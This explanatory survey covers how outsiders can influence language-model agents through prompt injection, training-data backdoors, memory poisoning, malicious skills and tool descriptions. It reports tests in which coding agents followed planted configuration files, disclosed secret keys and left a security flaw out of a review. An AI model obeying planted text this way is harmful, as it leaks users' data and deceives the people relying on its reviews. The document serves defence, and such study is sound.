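# Can an Outsider Influence an AI Model Through Its Inputs Alone? Routes, Evidence and Defences

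## What the operator controls and what an outsider can reach

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and produces the words most likely to follow. Companies have built such models into chatbots, search engines, email assistants and coding tools. In most of these products the model reads much text that neither the company nor its customer wrote, such as web pages, incoming mail and other people's code, and some of that text can change what the model does. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this effect prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list of risks for language-model applications since 2023.

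The operator runs the model for users and chooses its instructions, tools, filters and settings. The user gives it tasks. An outsider is a person or organisation that is neither operator nor user and can only write content that the model may read. How much an outsider can achieve depends first on how the model's input is put together and who controls each part.

### How a context comes together

The context is all the text and other input a model has when it produces its next output. Damianakis and Psounis write it as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions; u is the user's message; and d is a set of data segments, which may include retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs, replies from other models and stored memories. The model is meant to follow s and u and to treat d as material to work on.

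In the system prompt for an email assistant, the operator asks for short answers and lists two tools, one for reading the inbox and one for sending mail. The user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The harness, which is the software that assembles the model's context and carries out its actions, passes both texts to the model, and the model outputs a request to open the inbox. The harness opens it, adds the messages to the context as d, and runs the model again on the whole context. This time the model outputs a summary. A model that uses tools in this way is called an agent. The context now includes text written by everyone who emailed the user that morning.

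The three parts reach the model as a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library for open models, describes how this happens. A developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A template then turns the list into one run of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds special markers to show where each message begins and who is speaking. The documentation gives the example of two chat models that were trained from the same base model but use different markers. Either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. The markers are therefore a convention that each model learns in training.

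OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) shows how this works for the company's gpt-oss models. The format has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) and tool. In the worked example, a user asks about the weather and the model calls a weather tool. The harness then combines the instructions, the question, the model's reasoning so far, its tool call and the tool's answer into one string, which ends with a marker that opens the model's next message. The text usually called the system prompt goes into the "developer" message, because OpenAI keeps the "system" role for more basic settings.

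Nothing in the arithmetic keeps the parts separate. A language model of the usual kind computes, for each new token, a weighted sum over all the tokens so far, which Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, set out in the standard form:

h = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₜvₜ

Each v is a list of numbers that the model has computed for one earlier token, and the weights α add up to one. The sum runs over every position, whether the operator, the user or a stranger wrote the words there. A role marker is part of the sequence, so it can influence the weights and the values, but only as far as the model has learned in training to respond to it. Ordinary software can store commands and data separately and prevent the data from being executed, but a language model has no such partition.

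Vendors try to train models to give each role a level of authority, which determines whether a piece of text should be treated as the operator's instruction, the user's instruction or mere data. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of intended behaviour, ranks the company's fixed rules first, followed by system, developer and user messages, and then guidelines that context can override. Tool output, quoted text and the model's earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the message formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that all of them reduce to three levels, with system above user and user above tool. The formats differ in ways that can confuse developers. For instance, Anthropic's interface puts tool results inside user messages, in marked blocks that still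 count as tool output. *When Context Gets Root* also notes that Anthropic describes its ranking as non-strict.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, and the new version includes an updated chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The division of labour looks familiar, with OpenAI setting boundaries, developers directing applications within them and users directing the work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the changes line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

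All of this describes what a model should do with a label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured whether the label registers inside the model. They wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity. Since the text was the same each time, a probe could learn only the effect of the marker. They then ran the probes on a harmless conversation about gardening. With correct markers, the passages of model reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average. With every marker removed, the figure was 83%. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words, it was 85% again, so the style of the passages had more influence than the label.

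That experiment is a case study of one small open model, though Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. Probes of this kind work only where researchers can look inside the model. Still, the probe results are fairly strongly linked to behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes showed the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where they showed the most. Operators can therefore hope that training has taught a model to treat tool output as only tool output, but the format does not guarantee it.

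### Six levels of access

Deployment-level access means control over any part of how a model is served. Two firms often share this control. A provider such as OpenAI holds the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and runs the servers, while an operator rents the model through a programming interface, writes the system prompt and builds the harness. The table ranks the levels of access from most to least control.

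| Level of access | What the holder can change | Whose sessions it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | Every session that runs on those weights |
| Serving infrastructure | The running software, its memory, its filters, the assembly of the context | Every session on those machines |
| System prompt | Standing instructions and the list of tools | Every session of one application |
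| Developer's programming interface | The whole list of messages, including ones labelled as the model's own | The developer's own calls |
| User's chat box | The user's message | The user's own session |
| Content the model merely reads | One piece of the data | Any session that takes the content in |

The top three rows are deployment-level access in the ordinary sense. The fourth is a mixed case, because a developer account makes its holder an operator only of what they build, not of anyone else's product. The last column does not follow the ranking. Someone who talks a chatbot into saying something foolish usually affects only their own screen. A web page has less authority than any chat message, but another person's agent may read it while logged in to that person's mailbox.

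Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, arranges the points where attacks enter in a similar order, from the training data through the software supply chain and the servers to single requests. Lee adds that a provider cannot remove a weakness that came from training without an expensive retraining run. On the serving side, the provider can use ordinary measures such as isolating customers from one another, replacing access keys and filtering requests.

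Several published attacks start from one of the upper rows, so they don't show what an outsider can do. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) studies an attacker who can already edit the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Hossain and colleagues degraded the output of small, older models by altering the cached working state that a model keeps while it runs, which requires access to the serving infrastructure. Writing the start of the model's reply, a documented feature that Hugging Face recommends for getting answers in a fixed format, requires control of the message list and therefore access to the programming interface. An attacker without these kinds of access would first have to break into the software or trick someone into installing a doctored version, and the defences against that are those of conventional computer security. High success rates in this literature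 indicate how much damage an attacker could do after a break-in, but not what a stranger could do by email.

The bottom row can be less separate from the rest than an organisation chart suggests. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that predict a missing entry in a table from the table's other rows, which they receive as context, with no separate training step. When the whole table formed the context, three planted rows flipped almost all the targeted predictions. The attacker could write to the table and knew which row was being predicted, a strong assumption that fits a careless or hostile colleague better than a stranger on the internet. But the study's conclusion holds for any system that fills its context from a shared source: anyone who can write to the source, or change the pipeline that selects the rows, can influence the model's predictions.

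The planted rows contained no instructions. A model that perfectly obeyed the rule "never follow commands found in data" would still have made the wrong predictions, because its task was to use the data. No authority level could have prevented this, but a simple check outside the model, which looked for duplicates of the row in question, caught every planted row and raised a false alarm on about 2% of ordinary test rows.

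### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Damianakis and Psounis, whose main contribution is a taxonomy of injection techniques, define an injection by where the attacker's text x goes. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user, and x is in the user's message u. In indirect prompt injection a third party writes x into one of the data segments in d, and the model reads it while working for someone else. Either way the attacker wants the model to treat x as an instruction with high authority and to produce a response R that meets the attacker's objective O. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same text can work once and fail the next time, and success is a probability:

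Pr[ J(R, O) = 1 ]

where J is a fixed judge that returns 1 if the response achieves the objective against the rules of s or the real intent of u. A test estimates this quantity when it reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted under stated conditions.

Some cases are hard to classify. A user may paste a passage from a website into the chat box, which puts an outsider's words in u. OpenAI's specification gives quoted text no authority, even inside a user's message, but this works only if the model can tell that the text is a quotation. Exposure is better judged by who wrote the text than by where it appears. If an outsider wrote it and someone else's model read it, the risk is that of indirect injection.

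A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training to obtain content that the developer trained the model to refuse. Prompt injection requires an instruction to override, from the operator or the user, and the content it produces may be harmless. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of a customer-support bot that ends up recommending a competitor. A safety filter would not flag that reply, but the operator has lost control of the product. A person who gets forbidden material from a model with no system prompt has performed a jailbreak but not a prompt injection. The two can overlap, as when a web page induces someone's agent to produce forbidden material. An operator still has to test for them separately, since a model that refuses every dangerous request may forward a private document if the request looks routine.

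The literature on the indirect kind starts with *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Until early 2023, people who wrote about adversarial prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. This paper examined attacks by someone else. Companies had just begun to connect chat models to search engines and plug-ins, and Greshake and colleagues pointed out that such retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code from a stranger. Attacks on machine-learning systems had typically required optimisation algorithms and some technical skill, but an attacker could carry out this one by putting ordinary sentences where the model would read them.

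Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Microsoft's Bing Chat (which ran on GPT-4), code-completion tools and test applications they built. In one case, the chat assistant in Microsoft's browser could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page changed its behaviour. They classified the possible harms using categories from conventional security, including information theft, fraud, intrusion, the spread of malware, manipulated content and loss of service. They also raised the possibility that an injection could copy itself into an application's memory and survive into later sessions. Their evidence was qualitative: they showed that these things could happen in the products of that spring but did not measure how often. Every system they tested has long since changed, but their description of the problem has lasted, and the formula with s, u and d is a tidier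 version of it.

### Text that enters training

An outsider's writing can also reach a model much earlier, during training. Developers train language models on enormous collections of public web text, and anything on the web may end up in them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how much planted text it takes to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears in the context.

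Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to install a harmless backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when it encountered a trigger. The backdoor did not take hold with 100 documents, but it did with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

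This result concerns training data, though people often cite it as though it concerned prompt injection. Training-time text has to be in place before the developer collects the data, and any effect it has is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model carries it. Run-time text can appear at any moment, affects only the contexts that include it, and leaves the weights unchanged. A backdoor also needs someone to supply the trigger later, so the poisoner must either get the trigger into the context or wait for a user to type it. The 13-billion-parameter models are small by current standards, and making a model produce gibberish is easier than changing its behaviour in a subtle, useful way. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. An operator who rents a model has a good deal of control over what it reads at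 run time, but can do almost nothing about its training data except ask how the provider screens it.

### Four grades of influence

"Can an outsider influence the model?" is too broad a question to test, because a yes may mean any of four very different grades of influence.

1. **Reach.** The outsider's text gets into the context.
2. **Effect.** The text changes one output or one action.
3. **Persistence.** The change lasts beyond the session in which the model read the text.
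4. **Parity.** The outsider gains as much influence over the model as the operator has.

Whether an outsider can get content into the model's context depends on how the system is built. The operator can find out by logging what the harness puts into the context. A system that reads email or the open web lets outsiders do this by design.

Measuring an input's effect requires an experiment with a comparison, since a model may do the unwanted thing anyway. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested code-writing models on programming tasks where a comment in the surrounding code asked for something insecure, and compared the results with those for benign instructions. The tests covered ten common classes of web vulnerability, with 700 completions from each model in each condition. The researchers placed the comment in the context every time, and they state that they measured compliance, not the success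 of a whole attack. To estimate the risk in a real product, one has to multiply such a figure by the chance that an outsider's comment would reach the context. That chance may be near one for a tool that opens unfamiliar code and near zero for a tool that sees only a firm's own code.

An outsider's influence persists only if something has changed on the operator's or user's side, such as a saved memory or a stored instruction file, so that a fresh session goes wrong without new contact with the outsider's text. If an agent visits the same web page every morning and goes wrong each time, that is repeated reach and effect rather than persistence, and it stops when the page changes or the operator blocks it.

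Parity with the operator is the hardest standard for an outsider to meet. Guo and Cai note that a malicious input compromises the answer to that input or to similar ones, whereas a malicious system prompt can affect every later interaction. An operator's influence likewise covers all users and all sessions. The operator also controls things that are not text in the context: which tools the model has, which filters check its output and which version of the model runs. Faults in a harness can give an outsider's words a higher authority level, as He and colleagues found, and the model may then treat those words as it would the operator's for the length of that session. Even then, only the operator can rewrite the system prompt, withdraw a tool or shut the service down the next day.

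## Listing the places where outside text enters during a task

An operator can list the places where outside text enters by logging what the harness puts into the context. The operator first runs the system on a range of ordinary tasks and splits the log by source. For each source, the operator then asks who can write to it, whether the user has to do anything before the model reads it, what authority level it receives, and what the model can do after reading it.

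One tool result often contains text from several authors, and each needs its own line in the list. A search tool returns titles and summaries from a dozen websites, and a customer record has some fields that staff filled in and others that the customer typed. The label "internal" doesn't help much in identifying who wrote the text, because it describes where a company keeps it. A support desk's ticket database sits on the company's own servers but consists largely of strangers' complaints.

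The user's role in bringing in outside text varies by task. A user may paste a document into the chat, ask for a summary of their inbox without knowing what is in it, or set up an agent that runs whenever a message arrives. In the last case, an outsider can choose when the model runs by sending a message.

The inventory should record both the level of authority the designers intended and the level the harness actually assigns, because harness faults can give outside text more authority than intended. The entry for what the model can do next should cover every tool available in the session, including those the task doesn't need. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. A good inventory shows which sessions combine all three.

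### Why the common routes are open

Anyone can publish a web page. An agent with a search tool reads pages its user has never seen, because the search engine and the model select them after the user asks a question. Knowing who owns a site doesn't reliably show who wrote its text, since shops, forums and newspapers publish what their visitors write.

A mailbox accepts messages from anyone who knows its address, and many calendars accept invitations the same way. An outsider needs permission to edit or comment on a shared document, but firms routinely give that permission to clients and suppliers. Outsiders can also send documents as attachments.

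Public code projects invite contributions. On GitHub, a website that hosts such projects, anyone with an account can open an issue (a public report of a fault) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code with a written description). Microsoft (2026) counts issues, pull request descriptions and comments as untrusted content when an agent processes them. The proposed files are also outside text, as are the comments inside any third-party code that the project uses.

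Replies from online services are the easiest to leave off the list because they look like machine data. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, includes tool responses among the channels an attacker may control, and has in mind someone who has compromised an upstream data source. But many services pass on text written by their own users, such as marketplace listings, so their replies contain strangers' text even without a break-in.

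### A worked example

Suppose a firm gives each employee an assistant that can read and send mail, read and change the calendar, and search the web. Its inventory might look like this.

| Input | Who can write to it | Can an outsider? | What the user does first | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The firm | No | Nothing | Operator |
| Chat message | The employee | Only if the employee pastes outside text | Types it | User (pasted text: data) |
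| Mail from outside the firm | Anyone with the address | **Yes** | Asks about the inbox | Data |
| Mail from colleagues | Staff | Second-hand, through forwarded or quoted text | Asks about the inbox | Data |
| Attachments | Whoever made the file | **Yes** | Asks about the message | Data |
| The employee's own calendar entries | The employee | Second-hand, through copied text | Asks about the day | Data |
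| Invitations | Anyone who can send one | **Yes** | Asks about the day | Data |
| Search titles and summaries | Site owners | **Yes** | Asks something that needs a search | Data |
| Web pages the assistant opens | Site owners and their visitors | **Yes** | The same; the assistant picks the page | Data |

Strangers can write directly into five of the nine inputs, and their words can reach three more indirectly. Only the system prompt is closed to them. A few of these answers depend on settings the firm has to look up, such as whether the calendar shows an invitation before the employee accepts it.

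The table has no column for what the assistant can do after reading each source, because all the tools stay on for the whole session and every row would be the same. A web page that the assistant opened to check a train time therefore shares the context with the morning's mail, and the assistant could then send a message to anyone. If the firm removed the sending tool from sessions that include web search, the rows would differ and the column would be worth adding.

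### False instructions and false information

An outsider who can write to one of these inputs can use it to give the model an instruction or false information. Suppose the employee asks the assistant which hotel a client has booked for a meeting. An outsider could send an email telling the assistant to forward private files, which is an instruction nobody authorised. The outsider could instead send an email that names the wrong hotel. That email contains no instruction, but it leads the assistant to give a wrong answer while doing what the employee asked.

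A model can refuse an unauthorised instruction, but refusing doesn't help when an email names the wrong hotel, just as it didn't help against the planted rows in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*. The assistant has to rely on something in the mailbox to answer at all. The remedy is to check the claim against a source that the same outsider couldn't have written, or at least to show the user where the claim came from.

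Whether a sentence in outside text is content or a command depends on the task. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence asking the reader to send a completed report to an address. That sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out what the document says.

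In a mixed case, an instruction has the effect of false information. In another of their examples, the user asks for a summary of an invoice, and planted text makes the agent report a total of $50 instead of $500. The agent takes no unexpected action, so a check on which tools it uses finds nothing wrong. In the same way, planted text can send a payment the user requested to the wrong account.

### What a list of channels misses

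Chang and colleagues' November 2026 classification has nine dimensions with two categories each. It classifies an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads it, so the same words can fall into different categories in different products.

| Dimension | Categories | Why it matters to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted under the system's policy | Limits on untrusted text don't apply to a trusted source that an attacker has got into |
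| Fragmentation | One planted text, or several that combine | A filter that checks inputs one by one may find each harmless |
| Visibility | Visible or hidden in the view a person inspects | A reviewer may approve text that the screen never showed |
| Interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after translation or decoding | The model may understand what the reviewer or filter can't |
| Conditionality | Unconditional, or dependent on a stated condition | A test that doesn't meet the condition finds nothing |
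| Agent state | Leaves the agent's stored state alone, or aims to change it | Deleting the original text may not end the effect |
| Topic | Unrelated or related to the user's task | Related instructions are harder to tell from the material itself |
| Intended effect | Changes the choice of actions, or only their content | Checks on tool names miss wrong amounts and recipients |
| Original task | Disrupts it or preserves it | A correct answer doesn't rule out a harmful side effect |

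The office assistant's inventory lists mail from outside as a single row, but the same email could contain a one-off request or a rule meant for the assistant's memory that has no effect until a certain subject comes up. A control that stops the first may not stop the second. The operator can shorten the work by ruling out attempts that can't succeed on the system. For instance, an assistant that stores nothing between sessions has no lasting state to change. The operator then has to test the remaining attempts for each open input.

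Tests that ignore these distinctions can make a system seem safer than it is. Chang and colleagues checked nine published benchmarks to see which pairs of categories ever occurred together in one attack. Of 144 possible pairs, 19 never did. Among the 36 pairs made up only of the less common categories, such as hidden, conditional or state-changing, 15 never did.

They then took 40 attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks, and had a language model rewrite them so that each attack depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only content. With no added defence, none of the 40 original attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, but 17.5% of the rewritten ones did. For the older GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from zero to 45%. The rewriting could also alter the user's task and the test for success, so these three properties may not account for the whole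 rise, and 40 cases is a small set. The rewritten text still arrived through the benchmark's existing channels, so a list of channels would have been the same for both sets.

The classification covers only instructions, so it leaves out false information such as a wrong total on an invoice. The operator therefore needs a separate record of which facts the system takes from each input and acts on.

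### Automated code review under test

GitInject, from June 2026, tested what outsiders can do through one family of open inputs in real products. Many software projects on GitHub run automatic jobs, called workflows, whenever someone proposes a change or reports a fault. AI vendors now supply agents that work inside these jobs to review the changes or sort the reports. Isbarov and colleagues tested five such workflows: two built on Anthropic's Claude Code Action, one on OpenAI's Codex Action, one on Google's Gemini CLI, and one on the coding agent Cline, which ran on OpenAI models.

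Four of the five workflows used the published example settings unchanged. For Gemini, the researchers switched to a different trigger because GitHub otherwise withholds a project's secrets from jobs started by outsiders' proposals. Google documents that trigger as an option, with a security warning. The Gemini results therefore come from a supported configuration that an operator would have to choose.

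The imagined attacker had an ordinary account and could open issues and pull requests, post comments and include files in a proposed change, but could not alter the project's main code or see its secrets. For each run, the test software created a new project, installed the workflow, submitted the outsider's contribution and waited for the job to finish. It then used GitHub's own interface to check what had happened, and deleted the project. Some attacks aimed to make the reviewer overlook a flaw, which leaves no trace in the project, so a language model judged those reviews and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

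Running the real service also showed which channels were closed to outsiders. One candidate attack, through the error logs of a failed test, worked in all five runs from the project owner's account. From an outsider's account the job never started, because GitHub leaves blank a field that the workflow checks. An inventory based on the documentation could easily have listed those logs as open to outsiders. Testing from an account with no privileges is the best way to find out who can write to an input.

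Outside text could reach the agent in two ways. First, the harness copied the text of pull requests and issues into the agent's task, at the user's authority level. Second, each of the three large vendors' tools looks in the project folder for a file of standing instructions (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md) and treats it as coming from the operator. The job had fetched the outsider's proposed version of the project, so the agent loaded the outsider's file.

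The study tested eleven named attacks in 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 combinations succeeded with at least one model. Attacks succeeded in three of seven combinations for Claude, five of five for Codex, five of eight for Gemini and two of three for Cline. Each product faced a different set of attacks, so these totals can't be used to rank them. The results by model are easier to compare. Each attack ran five times per model and worked either every time or never. The table leaves out the Cline workflow and attacks that only ran up costs.

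| Model | Attacks that worked through pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked through the configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
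| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused everything that came through pull request or issue text, yet seven followed instructions in the configuration file. The wording seems to have mattered little. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview disclosed a secret key when the request came in the configuration file, but not when the identical request came in a pull request description. Isbarov and colleagues also tested ten rewordings of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version in the configuration file worked and every version in the pull request text failed, though each ran only once.

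The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted the file, but the newest Gemini did not. The researchers decline to call this a trend because they tried only two attacks per model. All three vendors have since released newer models.

One attack combined false information with an instruction. The proposed code contained a security flaw next to a comment that described the code as safe. Claude found the flaw despite the comment in a comparison run without the planted configuration file, but left it out of its review when the file was present.

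Some attacks needed no special authority. Very long pull requests ran up the owner's bill in all four workflows where the researchers tried them. In the Claude workflow, a compliant answer cost $1.11 and a refusal cost $0.32, so text can cost the owner money even when the model refuses the request. Cline's workflow let anyone who could comment start the agent, which then disclosed private information about the owner's projects. Allowing only project members to start the agent closes that route to strangers.

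No single setting stopped every attack. GitHub's standard step for fetching code leaves an access token on the machine by default, but a one-line change prevents this without hindering the agent's reviews. Taking away the agent's command-line tools blocked the tested thefts through the configuration file, but not the attack on the agent's judgment, which used no commands. To guard against that attack, the project has to exclude outside authors or have a person check what the agent approves.

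Isbarov and colleagues reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and waited for the agreed period to pass before they released their test software. They don't list what each company changed. Other notices record related fixes:

- **Claude Code Action.** According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, versions before 1.0.74 loaded a tool-settings file from the outsider's proposed change. The newer version restores that file and a settings folder from the project's own branch.
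- **Claude Code.** Microsoft found separately that the agent's file-reading tool escaped restrictions that applied to its command line and could reach secret keys. Anthropic blocked this in version 2.1.128.
- **Gemini CLI.** Google's fix came in April, before the study appeared. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the tool used to trust the project folder automatically when it ran unattended. Operators now have to set that trust themselves.

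These fixes cover particular files and tools. The wider problem is harder to remove, because a project's genuine conventions have to reach the agent somehow, and a file the agent could ignore would be of little use. The vendor decides which files the agent is meant to follow, and the set grew during the study, so an operator who has listed them all has to check the list again after every update.

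## Routes that last or gain authority

The planted configuration file in the GitInject tests gave an outsider nearly the operator's authority, but only for one automated job. Influence can last longer if the outsider's text, or something derived from it, ends up in an agent's memory, in a skill or tool the user has added, or in a store of past answers. Text can also gain authority when a harness saves a task for later or hands it to another agent.

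### Stored memory

A language model keeps nothing between sessions by itself. Agents with memory repeat a cycle, which Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write as two steps:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

When session t ends, the update U adds material from the session's record τ to the memory M. When a new session begins, the retrieval step ρ selects entries from M that seem relevant to the user's request x, and the harness puts them into the context as c. If the agent read a stranger's email, the email is part of τ, and U may store some of it. The stored text influences what the model does in a later session only if ρ retrieves it and the model acts on it.

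The attacker in MemoryDojo has about the least access an outsider can have. They add text once, to one tool result, and don't control any user requests, later tool results or part of the memory software. The agent then continues with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The benchmark has 155 such sequences of 3 to 60 task sessions, and 31 of them begin with harmless conversations, about 48 on average, that fill the memory.

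Yang and colleagues measure lasting influence in two ways. Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. Task-level reach is the share of all later sessions in which it does so. If the agent does what the attacker wanted in one of a run's twenty later sessions, the run counts fully towards behavioural reach but has a task-level reach of only 5%. Neither measure includes the session in which the agent first read the text, so immediate success isn't counted as lasting influence.

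None of the five memory systems in the study was immune, though they differed considerably. Adapting the text to the memory system raised the attacker's success rate by roughly 2% to 31%. The study also distinguishes two ways planted text can survive. The original entry may stay in memory, or the agent may act on it and record what it did, creating new entries with the same content. Deleting only the original entry would leave those copies in place.

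*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten undefended agents. With clean memory, they completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly. Poisoned memory moved their answers toward the attacker's target 55% to 67% of the time, so high accuracy with clean memory did not indicate that an agent was safe. Memories that kept incoming text as whole records were the most vulnerable, those that summarised it were somewhat less so, and those that split it into separate facts were less vulnerable still. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives planted text more chances to influence them.

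*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) reports the largest set of runs, 14,293 across 24 models. The paper examines named pieces of state, such as a tool or a preference, that an agent system keeps and reactivates later. In 2,000 baseline runs, where the system started fresh each time, agents completed 74.7% of tasks. With the persistence mechanisms switched on, they completed 74.4% and 74.6% in two further sets of 2,000 runs. Their behaviour had drifted by about 5%, which an operator monitoring only task success would not have noticed.

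How long an injection lasted depended on its type. On one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, planted preferences and instructions still held in all ten trials after ten turns of conversation. A planted sign-off style fell from nine trials to one, and the model rejected false facts that contradicted what it had learned in training. A 20-turn test on three other models gave the same result for preferences, but two of the three came to accept the false facts. In three of the twelve combinations of model and injection type, the effect was absent right after the injection but present in every trial at turn 20, so a test of only the first answer would miss it.

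These results are weaker evidence about outsiders than their number suggests. Some of the injections went into the system prompt or registered a tool, which requires deployment-level access, and persistence over 20 turns does not show persistence across sessions. Most of the models are also old. Wang withdrew several statistics from earlier versions because the underlying records were missing, which makes the remaining counts easier to trust.

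The defence comparison is more widely useful. Asking a model to check its own answer within the same context had no effect on GPT-4o mini and raised Claude Sonnet 4's contamination rate from 70% to 80%. Checking in a separate call, without the contaminated context, reduced contamination by a median of 36.5% across eight models. Comparing answers with outside references left contamination at 10% or less on seven of the eight, but this requires clean references collected beforehand.

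To protect memory itself, the security company Forcepoint proposes storing each entry with its source, the source type, a risk score and whether the user confirmed it. New entries that contradict old ones would wait for the user's approval, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026). The proposal is sensible but lacks test results. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studied poisoning through a single document, left deletion, user review and source-aware editing to future work. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found few defences designed for memory. Users of products that list stored memories can at least read the list from time to time.

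### Skills that users install

A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of task, such as editing a spreadsheet, often with helper scripts. Users download skills from public marketplaces. In the harnesses that He and colleagues examined, an installed skill's name and description load at the system level, and its main text loads at the user level when the agent uses the skill. Installing a skill therefore gives its author high authority by design.

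*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 48 harmful instructions embedded in skills with up to eight ordinary tasks, which made 139 test sandboxes. The user was honest, and the attacker controlled only the skill files. The figures are the share of sandboxes in which the agent attempted the harmful action.

| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Nemotron 3 Super |
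|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 52.5% | 12.2% |
| General security rules in the system prompt | 26.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Warning in the system prompt that names the exact attack | 23.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Guardian model filters skills as the agent reads them | 12.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Guardian model rewrites skills before the session | 7.2% | 5.0% | 2.9% |

The third row is directly relevant to whether an outsider can match the operator. The system prompt forbade the exact action that the skill requested, which a real operator would not have known in advance, and the agent still attempted it in nearly a quarter of the sandboxes.

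The guardian is a second model that reads the skill and passes on a cleaned version, so the working agent never sees the original. Task success stayed level or rose for Claude, but fell by about four to seven percentage points for the other two. When the guardian rewrote skills in advance, it merged each skill's supporting documents into one file, and a skill for making presentations lost about half its content.

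Fujinuma and colleagues then reworded the harmful instructions without changing what they asked for. They used 43 pairs of task and injection, chosen because the rewordings worked well on them, so the rates aren't comparable with those in the table. With no guardian, at least one version succeeded on 81.4% of the pairs. Rewriting in advance reduced this to 39.5%, and filtering during the session reduced it to 18.6%. Rewriting had been the better defence for Claude in the main test, so an operator choosing between the two should test them on varied wording.

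A user who installs a skill has agreed to let its author write instructions for the agent. This makes the author more like a software supplier than a stranger sending an email, and the usual precautions apply, such as reading the files first, preferring known publishers and reviewing each update. Fujinuma and colleagues cite an audit in which 26.1% of marketplace skills had at least one exploitable flaw. The user's decision matters less when the agent finds skills itself. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that some agents search public skill collections with considerable autonomy.

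### Tool descriptions

Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server that provides a tool also sends a description of it, which the harness puts into the context so that the model knows when to use the tool. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed that a tool's description could also contain instructions to the model.

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that the firm called this tool poisoning and used the term for two variants as well. In a "rug pull", the supplier changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. In "tool shadowing", one tool's description changes how the agent uses another. A later benchmark, MCPTox, has 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers. Most of the 20 agent set-ups it tested failed, and the more capable models were often easier to exploit.

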